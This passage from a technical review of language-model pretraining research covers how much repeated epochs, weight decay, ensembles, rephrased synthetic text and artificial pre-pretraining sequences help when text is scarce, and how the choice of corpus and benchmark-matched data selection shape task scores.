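The sum is lowest at about six epochs. Training for sixteen epochs still gives a better model than training for one, but a worse model than training for eight, which takes half the compute.

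This formula explained 95 percent of the variation in loss among the repeated runs, compared with 58 percent for the 2023 formula. It also explained 94 percent of the variation among the 2023 team's own published runs, compared with 84 to 87 percent for the 2023 formula.

The two formulas imply different ways to spend extra compute. Lovelace and colleagues tested both by training the model that is optimal under each formula, given 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

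| Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (every token counts as new) | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| 2023 (repeats lose value) | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| 2026 (repeats add a penalty) | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

The third model also had the lowest bits per byte on 19 language tasks. When text was scarce and compute was plentiful, a larger model trained for a few epochs did better than a smaller one trained for many.

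Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended the opposite in 2023. Lovelace and colleagues trace the difference to constants that Muennighoff's team took from Hoffmann's experiments. Those constants fitted the 2023 runs poorly, even where no text was repeated. Lovelace and colleagues refitted them to the 2023 runs and found that larger models and fewer epochs were then optimal under the 2023 formula too.

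The advice about four epochs depends less on the constants. On the text that Lovelace and colleagues used, the best value of R\* was 7.8, about half the 2023 value. With that value, four epochs would be worth 3.5 times the corpus instead of 3.7, while forty epochs would be worth 8.7 times the corpus instead of 15.2.

### Training methods that reduce memorization

The number of useful passes depends on how a developer trains the model. The main tool is weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each update and so makes it harder for the model to store exact passages. Developers usually set it to 0.1, a value that suits a single pass over abundant text.

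Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could become with 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. They tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs separately for each model size. The best weight decay was between 0.8 and 3.2, up to 32 times the usual value. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million at the usual value, but larger models were always better with the tuned values.

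They then trained several copies of a model on the same text, each with a different random starting point and order of documents, and averaged the copies' predictions. Three copies with 300 million parameters did better than the projected limit for a single model of any size. Kim and colleagues suggest that each copy learns different features of the text. When they averaged many copies, the results were best if each copy was somewhat overfitted, with twice the epochs and half the weight decay that suited a single model.

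| Method | Projected lowest loss | Text the standard method would need to match it | The same, for the largest models actually trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with tuned epochs and size | 3.75 | 1× | 1× |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.3× | 2.1× |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.2× | 3.75× |

The last column is better evidence than the projections, because the projections assume infinitely many infinitely large models. The gains also appeared on three sets of multiple-choice questions that Kim and colleagues had not looked at while choosing their methods. The best ensemble averaged 9 percent better on these than the best standard model.

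These experiments used at most 1.6 billion unique tokens. The fitted curves suggest that the advantage stays about the same with more text, but the largest corpora are thousands of times bigger.

Kim and colleagues also continued training an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies, each trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 percent. They describe this as a 17.5-fold saving in text, but part of it came from using smaller batches, which raised the score of a model trained on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 percent. The model trained on 73 billion tokens did not get the same improvement. The ensemble also needs eight times as much compute to answer a question.

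Lovelace and colleagues confirmed the value of weight decay in a separate set of runs. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the repetition penalty by about 70 percent. With 250 million unique tokens and 10¹⁹ operations, the stronger weight decay lowered perplexity from 23.1 to 20.3. It also made models slightly worse when they were trained on the text only once, so it is useful mainly when text is scarce.

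Hiding words in the input also helps. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-style models predict the next word twice for each passage, once from the normal text and once with random words hidden. The models have to learn patterns that hold when some words are missing, instead of relying on one exact sequence. Adding this method to strong weight decay lowered the loss at every model size from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues estimate that the gain equals having 1.3 times as much unique text, but each training step takes roughly twice the computation.

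The evidence from tasks is weaker. The largest reported gain was 10 points on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, but the model without hidden words scored 45 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Most of the other differences were within the margin of error.

The same experiments help explain why other researchers had found that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden words instead of predicting from left to right, did better than GPT-style models when text was scarce. Xu and colleagues reproduced this advantage with ordinary weight decay, where the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the GPT-style model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 for the diffusion model and 3.42 for the GPT-style model. Most of the apparent advantage had come from training the GPT-style models with too little protection against overfitting.

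### Whether larger models tolerate less repetition

Under the 2022 formula, moving from a small corpus to a larger one lowers the loss by the same amount for every model size. Xu and colleagues found that the gain increases with model size when text is scarce. A small model cannot learn everything in either corpus, so the larger one adds little. They propose a formula that combines the two limits:

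loss = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

In this formula, the benefit of more text depends on the size of the model because the sum is raised to a power. Xu and colleagues fitted the formula to corpora of 100 to 300 million tokens and used it to predict the losses for 400 million tokens. Its typical error was 0.006, compared with about 0.03 for the 2022 and 2023 formulas. The formula has no term for the number of epochs because the researchers chose the best number for each model and corpus.

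Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, kept the 2023 formula for repeated text but let R\* vary with the model and the corpus:

R\* = K · (U/N)^(−0.42) · N^(−0.41)

K is about 56,000. Both exponents are negative, so repeated text loses its value faster in larger models and in models with more unique tokens per parameter. With 3 billion parameters and 20 unique tokens per parameter, R\* is about 2.1. Four epochs would then be worth about as much as one epoch on 2.6 times as much unique text, compared with 3.7 times under the 2023 formula.

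Qin and colleagues recommend four epochs only for models with about 3 billion parameters and a ratio of tokens to parameters near Chinchilla's. They recommend more epochs for smaller models and fewer for larger models or those with more text. But the largest model in the fit had 600 million parameters, so the advice for 3 billion is an extrapolation. They tested extrapolation by fitting the formula to models with 14 and 30 million parameters and predicting the losses of models up to 20 times larger. The typical error was about 8 percent, or 0.24 on a loss of 3. The 2022 formula predicts that training a 1-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens instead of 20 billion would lower its loss by about the same amount.

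Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated text more directly. For each model size, they trained on different amounts of new text for one epoch and recorded the losses. They used these losses to find how much new text would give the same loss as a run with repeated text. Suppose a model trained on 100 million tokens for four epochs reaches the loss that 310 million new tokens would give in one epoch. The 300 million repeated tokens lowered the loss as much as 210 million more new tokens would have, so each is worth 0.7 of a new token.

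In models with 23 to 361 million parameters, a token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a new one. Chai and Xiong calculated that the average repeated token takes four or five epochs to fall to half the value of a new one with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and about ten with 300. Model size made little difference.

That seems to conflict with reports that large models tolerate less repetition, including one of Chai and Xiong's own experiments. When they trained every model on the same 1 billion tokens, the best number of epochs was 15 for a model with 127 million parameters and fewer than 4 for one with 2 billion. But when they increased the corpus in proportion to the model's size, the best number on web text stayed at about four for models with 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

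This is because the harm from repetition depends on R · N/U, the same quantity as in Lovelace and colleagues' penalty. Doubling the model's size doubles the harm if the corpus stays the same, but leaves it unchanged if the corpus doubles too. A developer with a fixed corpus should therefore train a larger model for fewer epochs, but this isn't necessary if the developer can collect more text for the larger model.

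The studies still disagree on several points.

| Study | Can repetition raise the loss? | Effect of more tokens per parameter on the value of repeats | Largest model in the main fit | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | No | None | 9 billion | 0.1 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | Yes | Smaller penalty | 1 billion | 0.1 and 1.0 |
| Qin and colleagues | No | Repeats are worth less | 600 million | Tuned, 0.1 to 1.6 |
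| Chai and Xiong | Yes | Repeats are worth more | 361 million | None |

The evidence favours a formula in which repeating text can raise the loss. Chai and Xiong could compare some of their repeated runs with a single epoch on the same text, and about a quarter of those runs ended with a higher loss than the single epoch. The formula that Qin and colleagues used cannot produce this result. Qin and colleagues may have seen less harm because they tuned weight decay, whereas Chai and Xiong used none.

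The disagreement about tokens per parameter matters more for large models. In a model with 32 billion parameters and 170 unique tokens per parameter, similar to the larger Olmo 3, a token in the second epoch is worth about 0.3 of a new one by the formula from Qin and colleagues. Chai and Xiong's measurements would put the value close to 1, if they hold at that size. Both figures are extrapolated from models less than a fiftieth as large.

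Chai and Xiong suspect that the July formula is misleading here because its authors inferred the value of repeats from a fitted curve. Where that curve is nearly flat, a tiny error in loss changes the inferred value a lot. This criticism is reasonable but may not fully explain the disagreement. When Chai and Xiong applied the same method to their own runs, they found no consistent trend, whereas Qin and colleagues found a decline. The two teams also used different text, optimisers and weight decay.

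Chai and Xiong found that the way a developer repeats text also matters. Reading one part of the corpus several times in a row before moving on raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with repeating the whole corpus from start to finish. Repetition harmed models trained on code sooner than those trained on prose, probably because code is more predictable. After 16 epochs, a small model trained on code was 0.16 bits per byte worse than at its best, while one trained on books was still at its best.

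### Text written by language models

A developer can also have a language model write new training text, and models can produce plenty of it. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. The concern is that a model can only write what it has already learned, and its output is less varied than human text. If each generation of models trains on the output of the last, rare words and ideas may gradually disappear, a process researchers call model collapse.

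In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models to compare ordinary web text, web text that a language model had rephrased, and textbook-style text that a model had written. They also tested mixtures in which one-third or two-thirds of the text was machine-written.

Rephrased text alone was no better than web text. But with larger amounts of training, a mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30 percent. Textbook-style text alone gave clearly higher losses on many kinds of writing, especially when there was little textbook-style text to train on. Models trained on mixtures with textbook-style text also showed some of the patterns that theories of model collapse predict, while those trained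 on rephrased text did not.

Rephrasing keeps the facts of the original document, which may be why it is safer than writing from scratch. The rephrasing model learned from a corpus of its own, so a small model that trains on the rephrased text also learns partly from that corpus.

Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by using models trained only on the same 200 million tokens. They had an ensemble of eight models generate text without a prompt, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on that text mixed with the original corpus. Mixing in the original text was essential to avoid collapse. The new model's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained on the original text alone and 3.32 for the ensemble. Even text from a single model of the same size helped, and the new model outperformed the one that wrote it. No new facts had entered the corpus, so the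 gain must have come from better use of the old ones.

In the "megadocs" experiments of March 2026, Kim and colleagues returned to rephrasing and generated many versions of each document. Loss on ordinary web text kept falling as they added more versions, as Xu and colleagues report. The test text was written by humans, so the model had not simply become better at predicting machine-written prose.

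Qin and colleagues found that rephrasing helps much less as models grow. They used a model with 1.7 billion parameters to rewrite each document up to 16 times, as questions, FAQs, tables or mathematical problems, then fitted the same formula as for repetition. The table shows the most that each method could add according to the published constants, in multiples of the original corpus, with 20 unique tokens per parameter.

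| Parameters | Repeating the text | Rephrasing the text |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | about 14 | about 35 |
| 600 million | about 4 | about 0.7 |
| 3 billion (extrapolated) | about 2 | about 0.1 |

Rephrasing was clearly better than repetition for models below 50 million parameters and clearly worse above 190 million. Extrapolating to larger models, Qin and colleagues conclude that rephrasing is ineffective at 7 billion parameters or more.

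That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The experiment used only one rephrasing model, and a small one, so a large model may have had little to learn from it. The share of rephrased text also changed along with its amount. With 16 rewrites per document, most of the training text is machine-written, a share far above the 30 percent that worked best for Kang and colleagues. The paper's formula also assumes that a rephrased token is never worth more than a new one, which rules out the 5- to 10-fold speed-up from replacing a third of the web text with rephrased text.

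Loss was a good guide to task performance when Qin and colleagues compared models trained on new, repeated and rephrased text. Models with the same loss had similar scores on reading and common-sense tasks, whichever kind of text they were trained on.

### Training on artificial sequences first

Some researchers briefly train a model on sequences that are not language before training it on real text. One kind consists of brackets of many types, such as "( [ ) ]", where every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket later in the sequence. Another records how a grid of cells changes over time under a fixed rule. A program can produce unlimited amounts of either. Researchers hope the model learns general skills, such as keeping track of earlier symbols, and then needs less real text. An early experiment reported a 33 percent reduction, based on one run of a model with 1 billion parameters.

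Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, provide the best evidence that training on synthetic data before real text helps. They trained models on about 1 billion tokens of brackets, then on real text from four mixtures. For models with 3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of real text, the brackets raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 1.6 points on one mixture and 1.2 on another. For models with 7 billion parameters, the average gain was 0.6 points. Replacing the brackets with an equal amount of extra real text gave almost no gain, so the additional training does not explain the result.

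The brackets improved the models' ability to find and copy something from earlier in a passage. They did not reliably improve the models' grammar, although earlier researchers had thought that was why the brackets worked. An artificial task that required remembering only which symbols had appeared, not where, lowered the average score by 7 points.

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, tested artificial sequences made from brackets, cell grids and a task of looking up named values, and found no benefit at equal compute. Even with only 100 million tokens of real text, training on that text repeatedly gave a lower loss than using part of the compute on artificial sequences. They first reproduced an earlier gain of 5.4 percent in perplexity from cell grids. The gain vanished when they chose better random starting values for the model's parameters, because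 the model without artificial training improved more. When they added artificial sequences to the usual training instead of replacing part of it, the sequences helped with 50 or 100 million tokens of real text, but not with 1 billion.

Random variation between training runs is another problem. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, trained models on brackets and then on one of six European languages, repeating each experiment with three random seeds. For the smallest models, they tested 48 combinations of language, tokenizer and bracket type. The brackets helped in all three runs for 20 combinations, hurt in all three for 6, and had effects that depended on the seed for the other 22. English had the most consistent gains, with improvements in all three runs for seven of its eight combinations.

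Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated only one of their comparisons with different seeds, so some of their smaller gains could be due to chance. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the larger models, where the benchmark average was higher at all 14 points measured during the three longest runs. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not vary the starting values that made the difference for Stern and colleagues, and they measured benchmark scores, while Stern and colleagues relied mainly on loss. Until someone tests better starting values on the larger models, repeating real text is the safer use of the compute.

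## With the amount of text held equal, does the choice of corpus matter?

The choice of corpus matters a lot, especially for models that people prompt rather than fine-tune. Two models trained on the same number of tokens from different sources can differ by tens of points on a task. But no corpus is best for every task, and part of one corpus's advantage over another comes from its resemblance to the tests.

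### Early comparisons

Google's T5 team ran one of the first direct tests in 2019. It trained copies of one model on six corpora, with about 34 billion training tokens each, and fine-tuned every copy on the same tasks.

| Corpus | Size | GLUE | SQuAD | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 745 GB | 83.3 | 80.9 | 71.4 |
| C4 without its filters | 6.1 TB | 81.5 | 78.8 | 68.0 |
| News pages from C4 | 35 GB | 83.8 | 80.4 | 72.4 |
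| Pages that Reddit users recommended | 17 GB | 84.0 | 81.4 | 71.4 |
| Wikipedia | 16 GB | 81.9 | 81.3 | 68.0 |
| Wikipedia and books | 20 GB | 83.7 | 82.1 | 73.2 |

Training covered the smallest corpus about eight times and the largest less than once. This difference probably had little effect, because T5's scores hardly changed even with 64 passes over a much smaller sample of C4.

Adding 4 GB of books to Wikipedia raised the SuperGLUE score by 5 points. The combined corpus also beat C4, and nearly all of its lead came from MultiRC, a reading test that draws heavily on fiction. On the strictest measure for that test, the model scored 50.9 when trained on Wikipedia and books, and 25.8 when trained on C4. Similarly, training on news pages raised the score on ReCoRD, a reading test about news articles, from 68.2 to 73.7.

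Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning*, found much larger differences when they prompted their models with a few solved examples of each task. They trained Korean GPT-style models with 1.3 billion parameters on parts of a corpus from NAVER, a Korean web company. They trained nearly all the models on about 150 billion tokens, which meant repeating the small corpora. The encyclopedia model overfitted, so they used a version saved earlier in training.

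| Pretraining text | Unique tokens | Film reviews (accuracy) | Reading (exact match) | Headline topics (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 150 billion | 84.6 | 56.2 | 59.6 |
| All sources | 56 billion | 84.4 | 55.1 | 51.9 |
| All sources | 6 billion | 74.7 | 36.7 | 30.2 |
| Blogs | 150 billion | 83.5 | 50.7 | 60.7 |
| Online communities and news | 150 billion | 54.2 | 9.0 | 8.2 |
| Question-and-answer site | 27 billion | 54.7 | 4.9 | 9.2 |
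| Encyclopedias | 1.7 billion | 53.8 | 0.7 | 28.0 |
| Question-and-answer site and encyclopedias | 28.7 billion | 59.2 | 42.1 | 42.8 |

The model trained on 6 billion tokens from all sources did far better than the one trained on 150 billion tokens from online communities and news. The second model did hardly better than always giving the most common answer, which would score 50.4 on the film reviews and 8.3 on the headlines. But the model trained on blogs alone did almost as well as the one trained on the whole corpus, so a model does not always need several sources.

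Combining two sources sometimes produced an ability that neither gave alone. A model trained on only the question-and-answer site or only the encyclopedias could barely do the reading task, but a model trained on both scored 42.1. Shin and colleagues suggest that predicting varied text is like practising many tasks, which teaches a model to learn a new task from examples. Their experiments fit this explanation but do not test it directly.

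Individual scores from these experiments are unreliable. When the researchers cut the blog corpus from 54 billion to 27 billion tokens, the reading score fell from 49.1 to 10.9, far below the score of the model trained on only 6 billion tokens from all sources. The published margins of error measure variation across prompts but not across repeated training runs, so some of these jumps could be due to chance. Still, the model trained on communities and news did badly on all three tasks, so its results are unlikely to be due to chance.

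Fine-tuning removed almost all of the difference. Afterward, the model trained on communities and news scored 91.4 on the film reviews and 86.4 on the headlines, and the model trained on all sources scored 91.8 and 86.5. This may be one reason the choice of corpus seemed less important when most developers fine-tuned their models.

Loss was also a poor guide to which corpus was better. Among the seven models trained on a single source, the one trained on online communities had the second-lowest loss on a mixed sample of Korean text, but it could not learn the tasks from examples. Within one training run, however, scores improved as loss fell.

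### How the corpus changes the link between loss and tasks

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) measured how the corpus affects this link. They trained Llama models, which are transformers, and Mamba models, which use a sequential design, all with about 420 million parameters. The training text came from FineWeb-Edu (web pages that a classifier rated as educational), C4, or the Pile (a mixture of web pages, books, papers and code) without its copyrighted parts.

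Including public models, they had more than 6,000 saved copies. For each copy, they measured the loss on general text and the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. The two losses followed this formula:

task loss = K · (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that a model trained on that corpus could reach on the general text and on the task. K and κ determine how much the task loss falls when the text loss falls. The researchers first estimated E₁ and E₂ from how each loss fell with more parameters and tokens, then fitted K and κ using 200 to 800 saved copies for each setup.

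If K is 1.2, κ is 1, E₁ is 2.5 and E₂ is 3, the task loss falls from 4.2 to 3.6 when the text loss falls from 3.5 to 3.0. A different corpus would have different constants, so a model trained on it could have the same text loss but a different task loss.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then changed one part of the setup at a time, retrained the model and checked whether the new copies lay on the old curve. Changing the corpus moved the curve a lot. Changing the tokenizer or architecture moved it only slightly, and changing the model's size, input length or optimiser settings had almost no effect.

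The one exception was some public models trained on FineWeb-Edu, which did not lie on the curve for that corpus. Unlike the researchers' own models, these use the same set of numbers to read tokens and to predict them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect that this explains the difference but did not test it.

They also published losses for pairs of models that had read about 8 billion tokens of the same corpus. Lower is better.

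| Corpus | Architecture | ARC-Easy | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 5.73 | 2.24 | 3.02 | 3.96 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 5.27 | 2.14 | 3.01 | 3.94 |
| The Pile | Llama | 5.96 | 4.46 | 3.26 | 4.18 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 6.07 | 4.51 | 3.23 | 4.14 |
| C4 | Llama | 6.25 | 5.33 | 2.95 | 3.76 |
| C4 | Mamba | 6.34 | 5.04 | 2.94 | 3.73 |

On three of the four tests, the corpus made a much larger difference than the architecture. The result is less clear on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. When trained on FineWeb-Edu, the two architectures differed by 0.46 on that test, almost as much as the Llama models trained on the best and worst corpora differed from each other.

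The best corpus also depended on the test. Training on FineWeb-Edu gave the best scores on the science questions and on MMLU's exam questions, while C4 gave the best scores on HellaSwag, which tests predicting how an everyday scene continues, and PIQA, which tests knowledge of how to do practical things. Models this small usually can't answer MMLU questions better than chance, so the large gap on MMLU may partly reflect familiarity with the format of exam questions.

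Architecture still matters despite these results, because a better architecture can reach a given loss with less computation, even if it stays on the same curve. To compare the benefits of better text and better models, researchers also need to know how much computation each saves.

### Better text compared with better models

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated both savings. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public training recipe (the architecture, optimiser and other settings) and a public corpus. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the corpora from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered web corpus. They trained models on combinations of recipes and corpora with up to 10¹⁹ operations and tested them on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy benchmarks.

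With a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 one helped as much as multiplying the budget by 12.0, and improvements in training recipes helped as much as multiplying it by 3.7. If the two gains are independent, they combine to a factor of about 44.

The effects of corpus and training recipe seem to be mostly independent. Patel and Han fitted a model in which each recipe and each corpus adds a fixed number of points to the score, whatever it is combined with. This model explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. A better corpus would therefore help about as much with an old recipe as with a new one.

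The twelvefold gain probably comes mainly from the kind of text rather than the larger size of the newer corpora. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ operations are enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. OpenWebText has about 9 billion, so even the oldest corpus would have been large enough to train this model without repeating text.

Patel and Han themselves doubt that the comparison holds for large models, for two reasons. First, many improvements in model design make very large training runs possible, for example by keeping training stable or reducing memory use, without making small runs more efficient. An experiment with 10¹⁹ operations shows almost none of this benefit. Olmo 3's main pretraining stage used about 100,000 times as much computation.

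Second, better text may help small models more. A small model can't learn everything in its training text, so the choice of text matters, while a large model may be able to learn from a mixture of good and bad pages. Keeping only the best pages may also require repeating them dozens of times. Patel and Han, citing *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), expect that much repetition to make a large model worse.

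They also note that task scores are noisier than loss, but they could not use loss because the models had trained on different text. They repeated runs with different random seeds to reduce the noise.

### Different corpora, different strengths

Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026), in *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, used small models to test whether a corpus can improve some abilities and not others. They compared the 1911 edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* with the BabyLM corpus of dialogue, speech to children and simple articles, using 10 million or 37 million words of each.

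The two corpora are very different. The average Britannica document has more than 1,000 words, while the average BabyLM document has fewer than nine because many are single lines of conversation. Britannica's sentences are also nearly three times as long as BabyLM's.

The researchers trained models of 360 million and 705 million parameters on each corpus. They also trained models of 58 million parameters, some on the text alone and others on the text plus the larger models' predictions. The table gives results for small models that learned from those predictions. BLiMP tests grammar. Entity Tracking tests whether a model can identify the final state after a series of changes, such as moving objects between boxes.

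| Corpus | Words | BLiMP | Entity Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britannica | 10 million | 64.7 | 37.1 |
| BabyLM | 10 million | 71.8 | 14.8 |
| Britannica | 37 million | 66.0 | 21.8 |
| BabyLM | 37 million | 76.3 | 17.1 |

The grammar result is convincing. Vaira and colleagues compared ten pairs of models with two random seeds each, and the models trained on BabyLM scored higher on BLiMP in all 20 comparisons. The tokenizer splits the BabyLM text into 1.37 times as many tokens, so these models also trained for longer. When the researchers shortened the training to match, the BabyLM models still led by 5.5 to 7.5 points.

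Britannica won 18 of the 20 comparisons on Entity Tracking, but the size of its lead is much less certain. With 37 million words, both small models in the table score close to the 20 percent expected from guessing. With 10 million words, the 22-point gap depends on learning from the larger models' predictions. Without those predictions, Britannica led by 3 points with one seed and BabyLM led by 6 with the other.

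Vaira and colleagues suggest that long articles about one subject teach a model to keep track of things, but they cannot confirm this with only two corpora. The texts also differ in sentence length, topic, style and age, any of which could matter. The choice of corpus made no difference on a set of questions about world knowledge, but this is weak evidence because all the models scored about 50 percent, the level of guessing.

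The same kind of disagreement between tests appears with ordinary web text. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, compared three English web corpora using models of 111 million to 1.3 billion parameters. One corpus gave the best results on English tests and another on Arabic tests.

### Why text that resembles the task helps

One explanation for these differences is that a model does best on tasks that resemble its training text. Such text contains the words and facts the task requires and shows how writers in the field use them. Krishna and colleagues had already found that pretraining on a task's own text could work about as well as pretraining on a much larger general corpus.

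In *The Effects of In-Domain Corpus Size on pre-training BERT*, Sanchez and Zhang (2022) trained versions of BERT on biomedical articles and compared them with the original, which they say was trained on 20 GB of general text. The table also includes PubMedBERT, an earlier biomedical model trained on about 21 GB.

| Model | Disease names (F1) | Cancer topics (F1) | Medical questions (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
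| BERT, general text | 84.3 | 79.0 | 54.4 |
| Biomedical text, 4 GB | 87.7 | 81.1 | 54.9 |
| Biomedical text, 8 GB | 87.9 | 82.5 | 53.4 |
| Biomedical text, 12 GB | 88.0 | 81.4 | 55.2 |
| PubMedBERT | 87.8 | 82.3 | 55.8 |

The 4 GB model was trained on a fifth as much text as the original BERT and with far fewer updates, but it beat BERT by 3.4 points at recognising disease names and by 2.1 at classifying cancer research. It was already 2.7 points ahead on disease names after one pass over its text. Tripling the biomedical corpus added little to its scores. The differences on the medical questions are small and inconsistent, which is unsurprising with only 1,000 labelled questions in the dataset.

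The comparison does not isolate the effect of the text, because Sanchez and Zhang also gave their models a new vocabulary, and only 52 percent of its tokens appear in BERT's. For example, "gastrointestinal" is one token in the new vocabulary but several in BERT's. Sanchez and Zhang believe the new vocabulary contributed to the improvement, but they did not test this by training a biomedical model with BERT's vocabulary.

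Other researchers disagreed about whether specialised pretraining was worthwhile. *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (2020), which introduced PubMedBERT, reports that training from scratch on biomedical text works substantially better than continuing to train a general model. *An Experimental Evaluation of Transformer-based Language Models in the Biomedical Domain* (2020) reports that further training of BERT on biomedical abstracts did not improve results enough to justify its cost. The two findings are compatible because the second study started from a general model, the approach the first had found to be weaker.

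### Selecting text that resembles benchmarks

A developer of a general model has no single field to aim at, but can use benchmarks as examples of what the model should be able to do. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) introduces a method for this called BETR. It selects web pages in three steps:

1. A small language model converts more than 14,000 benchmark questions and 10 million web pages into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
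2. Each question ranks all the pages by similarity, and each page keeps its best rank. If a page is 50,000th for one question and third for another, only the third place counts.
3. A simple classifier learns to recognise the top tenth of these pages. It then scores every page in the full collection, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring 10 percent of tokens.

The second step matters because a useful page may relate to only one question. When the researchers instead favored pages with high average similarity to all questions, the average score fell from 62.2 to 58.2.

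BETR, a method for selecting pages, was compared with other selection methods by training more than 500 models. Models trained on pages that BETR selected to suit ten common benchmarks needed between 36 and 56 percent of the computation that models trained on the best existing corpora needed to reach the same average score on those benchmarks. Models trained on unfiltered text needed 4.7 times as much computation as the BETR models.

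The reduction in computation varied with the task. On one collection of web text, BETR reduced the computation needed for ARC-Easy by a factor of 10.4, but by a factor of only 1.8 for WinoGrande, which tests whether a model knows what a pronoun refers to. The researchers think selection works best when the relevant knowledge is concentrated in particular pages. A page about photosynthesis can help with a science question, but the knowledge needed to interpret pronouns is spread over all kinds of text.

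Selecting text to resemble a single benchmark produced models that specialized in that benchmark. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on text resembling HellaSwag had the highest HellaSwag score, 61.5, but scored only 28.7 on MMLU, where guessing gives 25. A model of the same size trained on text resembling MMLU scored 53.0 on MMLU and 50.8 on HellaSwag. Both models were trained on 140 billion tokens from the same collection.

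Many quality filters use resemblance less directly. They are based on the assumption that a model improves if its training text resembles a small trusted set, such as Wikipedia or books (*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, 2025). But resemblance may not be why these filters help. According to the survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026), such a filter can improve task scores without improving the model's predictions of the trusted text itself.

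Training on text that resembles a task does not guarantee good performance on it. Shin and colleagues' news model sorted headlines better than the model trained on all sources when the prompt had no examples (48.0 against 42.8), but much worse when the prompt included them (14.4 against 59.6). The model had learned about headlines from the news text, but not how to learn from examples in a prompt.

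### Is a better corpus just closer to the benchmarks?

Developers usually keep the corpora whose models score highest on benchmarks. A corpus could therefore seem better because its text resembles the benchmarks, not because it makes models more capable in general. Patel and Han's twelvefold gain is open to this objection, because the developers of the 2025 corpus chose pages with a classifier trained to predict which text improves a model's performance, and Patel and Han then measured that performance with standard benchmarks.

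Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, tested the objection by comparing word frequencies. (This is a different team from the Kim and colleagues who studied repetition.) Their measure is:

mismatch = −Σ Q(w) · log₂ P(w)

Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are the word w, P(w) is that word's share of the corpus, and the sum covers every word in the benchmark. Suppose a benchmark consists of "cell" and "heat" in equal numbers. In a science corpus, "cell" is one word in 1,024 and "heat" is one in 2,048, which gives 10 bits and 11 bits, so the mismatch is their average, 10.5 bits. In a news corpus where each is one word in 4,096, the mismatch is 12 bits, so the science corpus is the closer match.

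The researchers trained 3.4-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens of C4, FineWeb-Edu or DCLM (a web corpus filtered to resemble clear explanations and answers to instructions). On all eight benchmarks in their main comparison, the corpus with the lower mismatch to the benchmark gave the higher score. C4 matched HellaSwag and PIQA most closely and gave the best results on both, although the two newer corpora have a better reputation.

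This is only a correlation, since the three corpora also differ in topic and filtering. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore selected text from within one corpus. They kept the 20% of its documents whose wording best matched seven benchmarks, trained models on 70 billion tokens from those documents, and compared them with models trained on a random selection. They also tested the models on four benchmarks not used in the selection.

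| Text from FineWeb-Edu | Parameters | Seven target benchmarks | Four other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 1.3 billion | 59.1 | 42.6 |
| Closest match | 1.3 billion | 61.9 | 43.4 |
| Random selection | 3.3 billion | 62.8 | 44.9 |
| Closest match | 3.3 billion | 64.6 | 45.6 |

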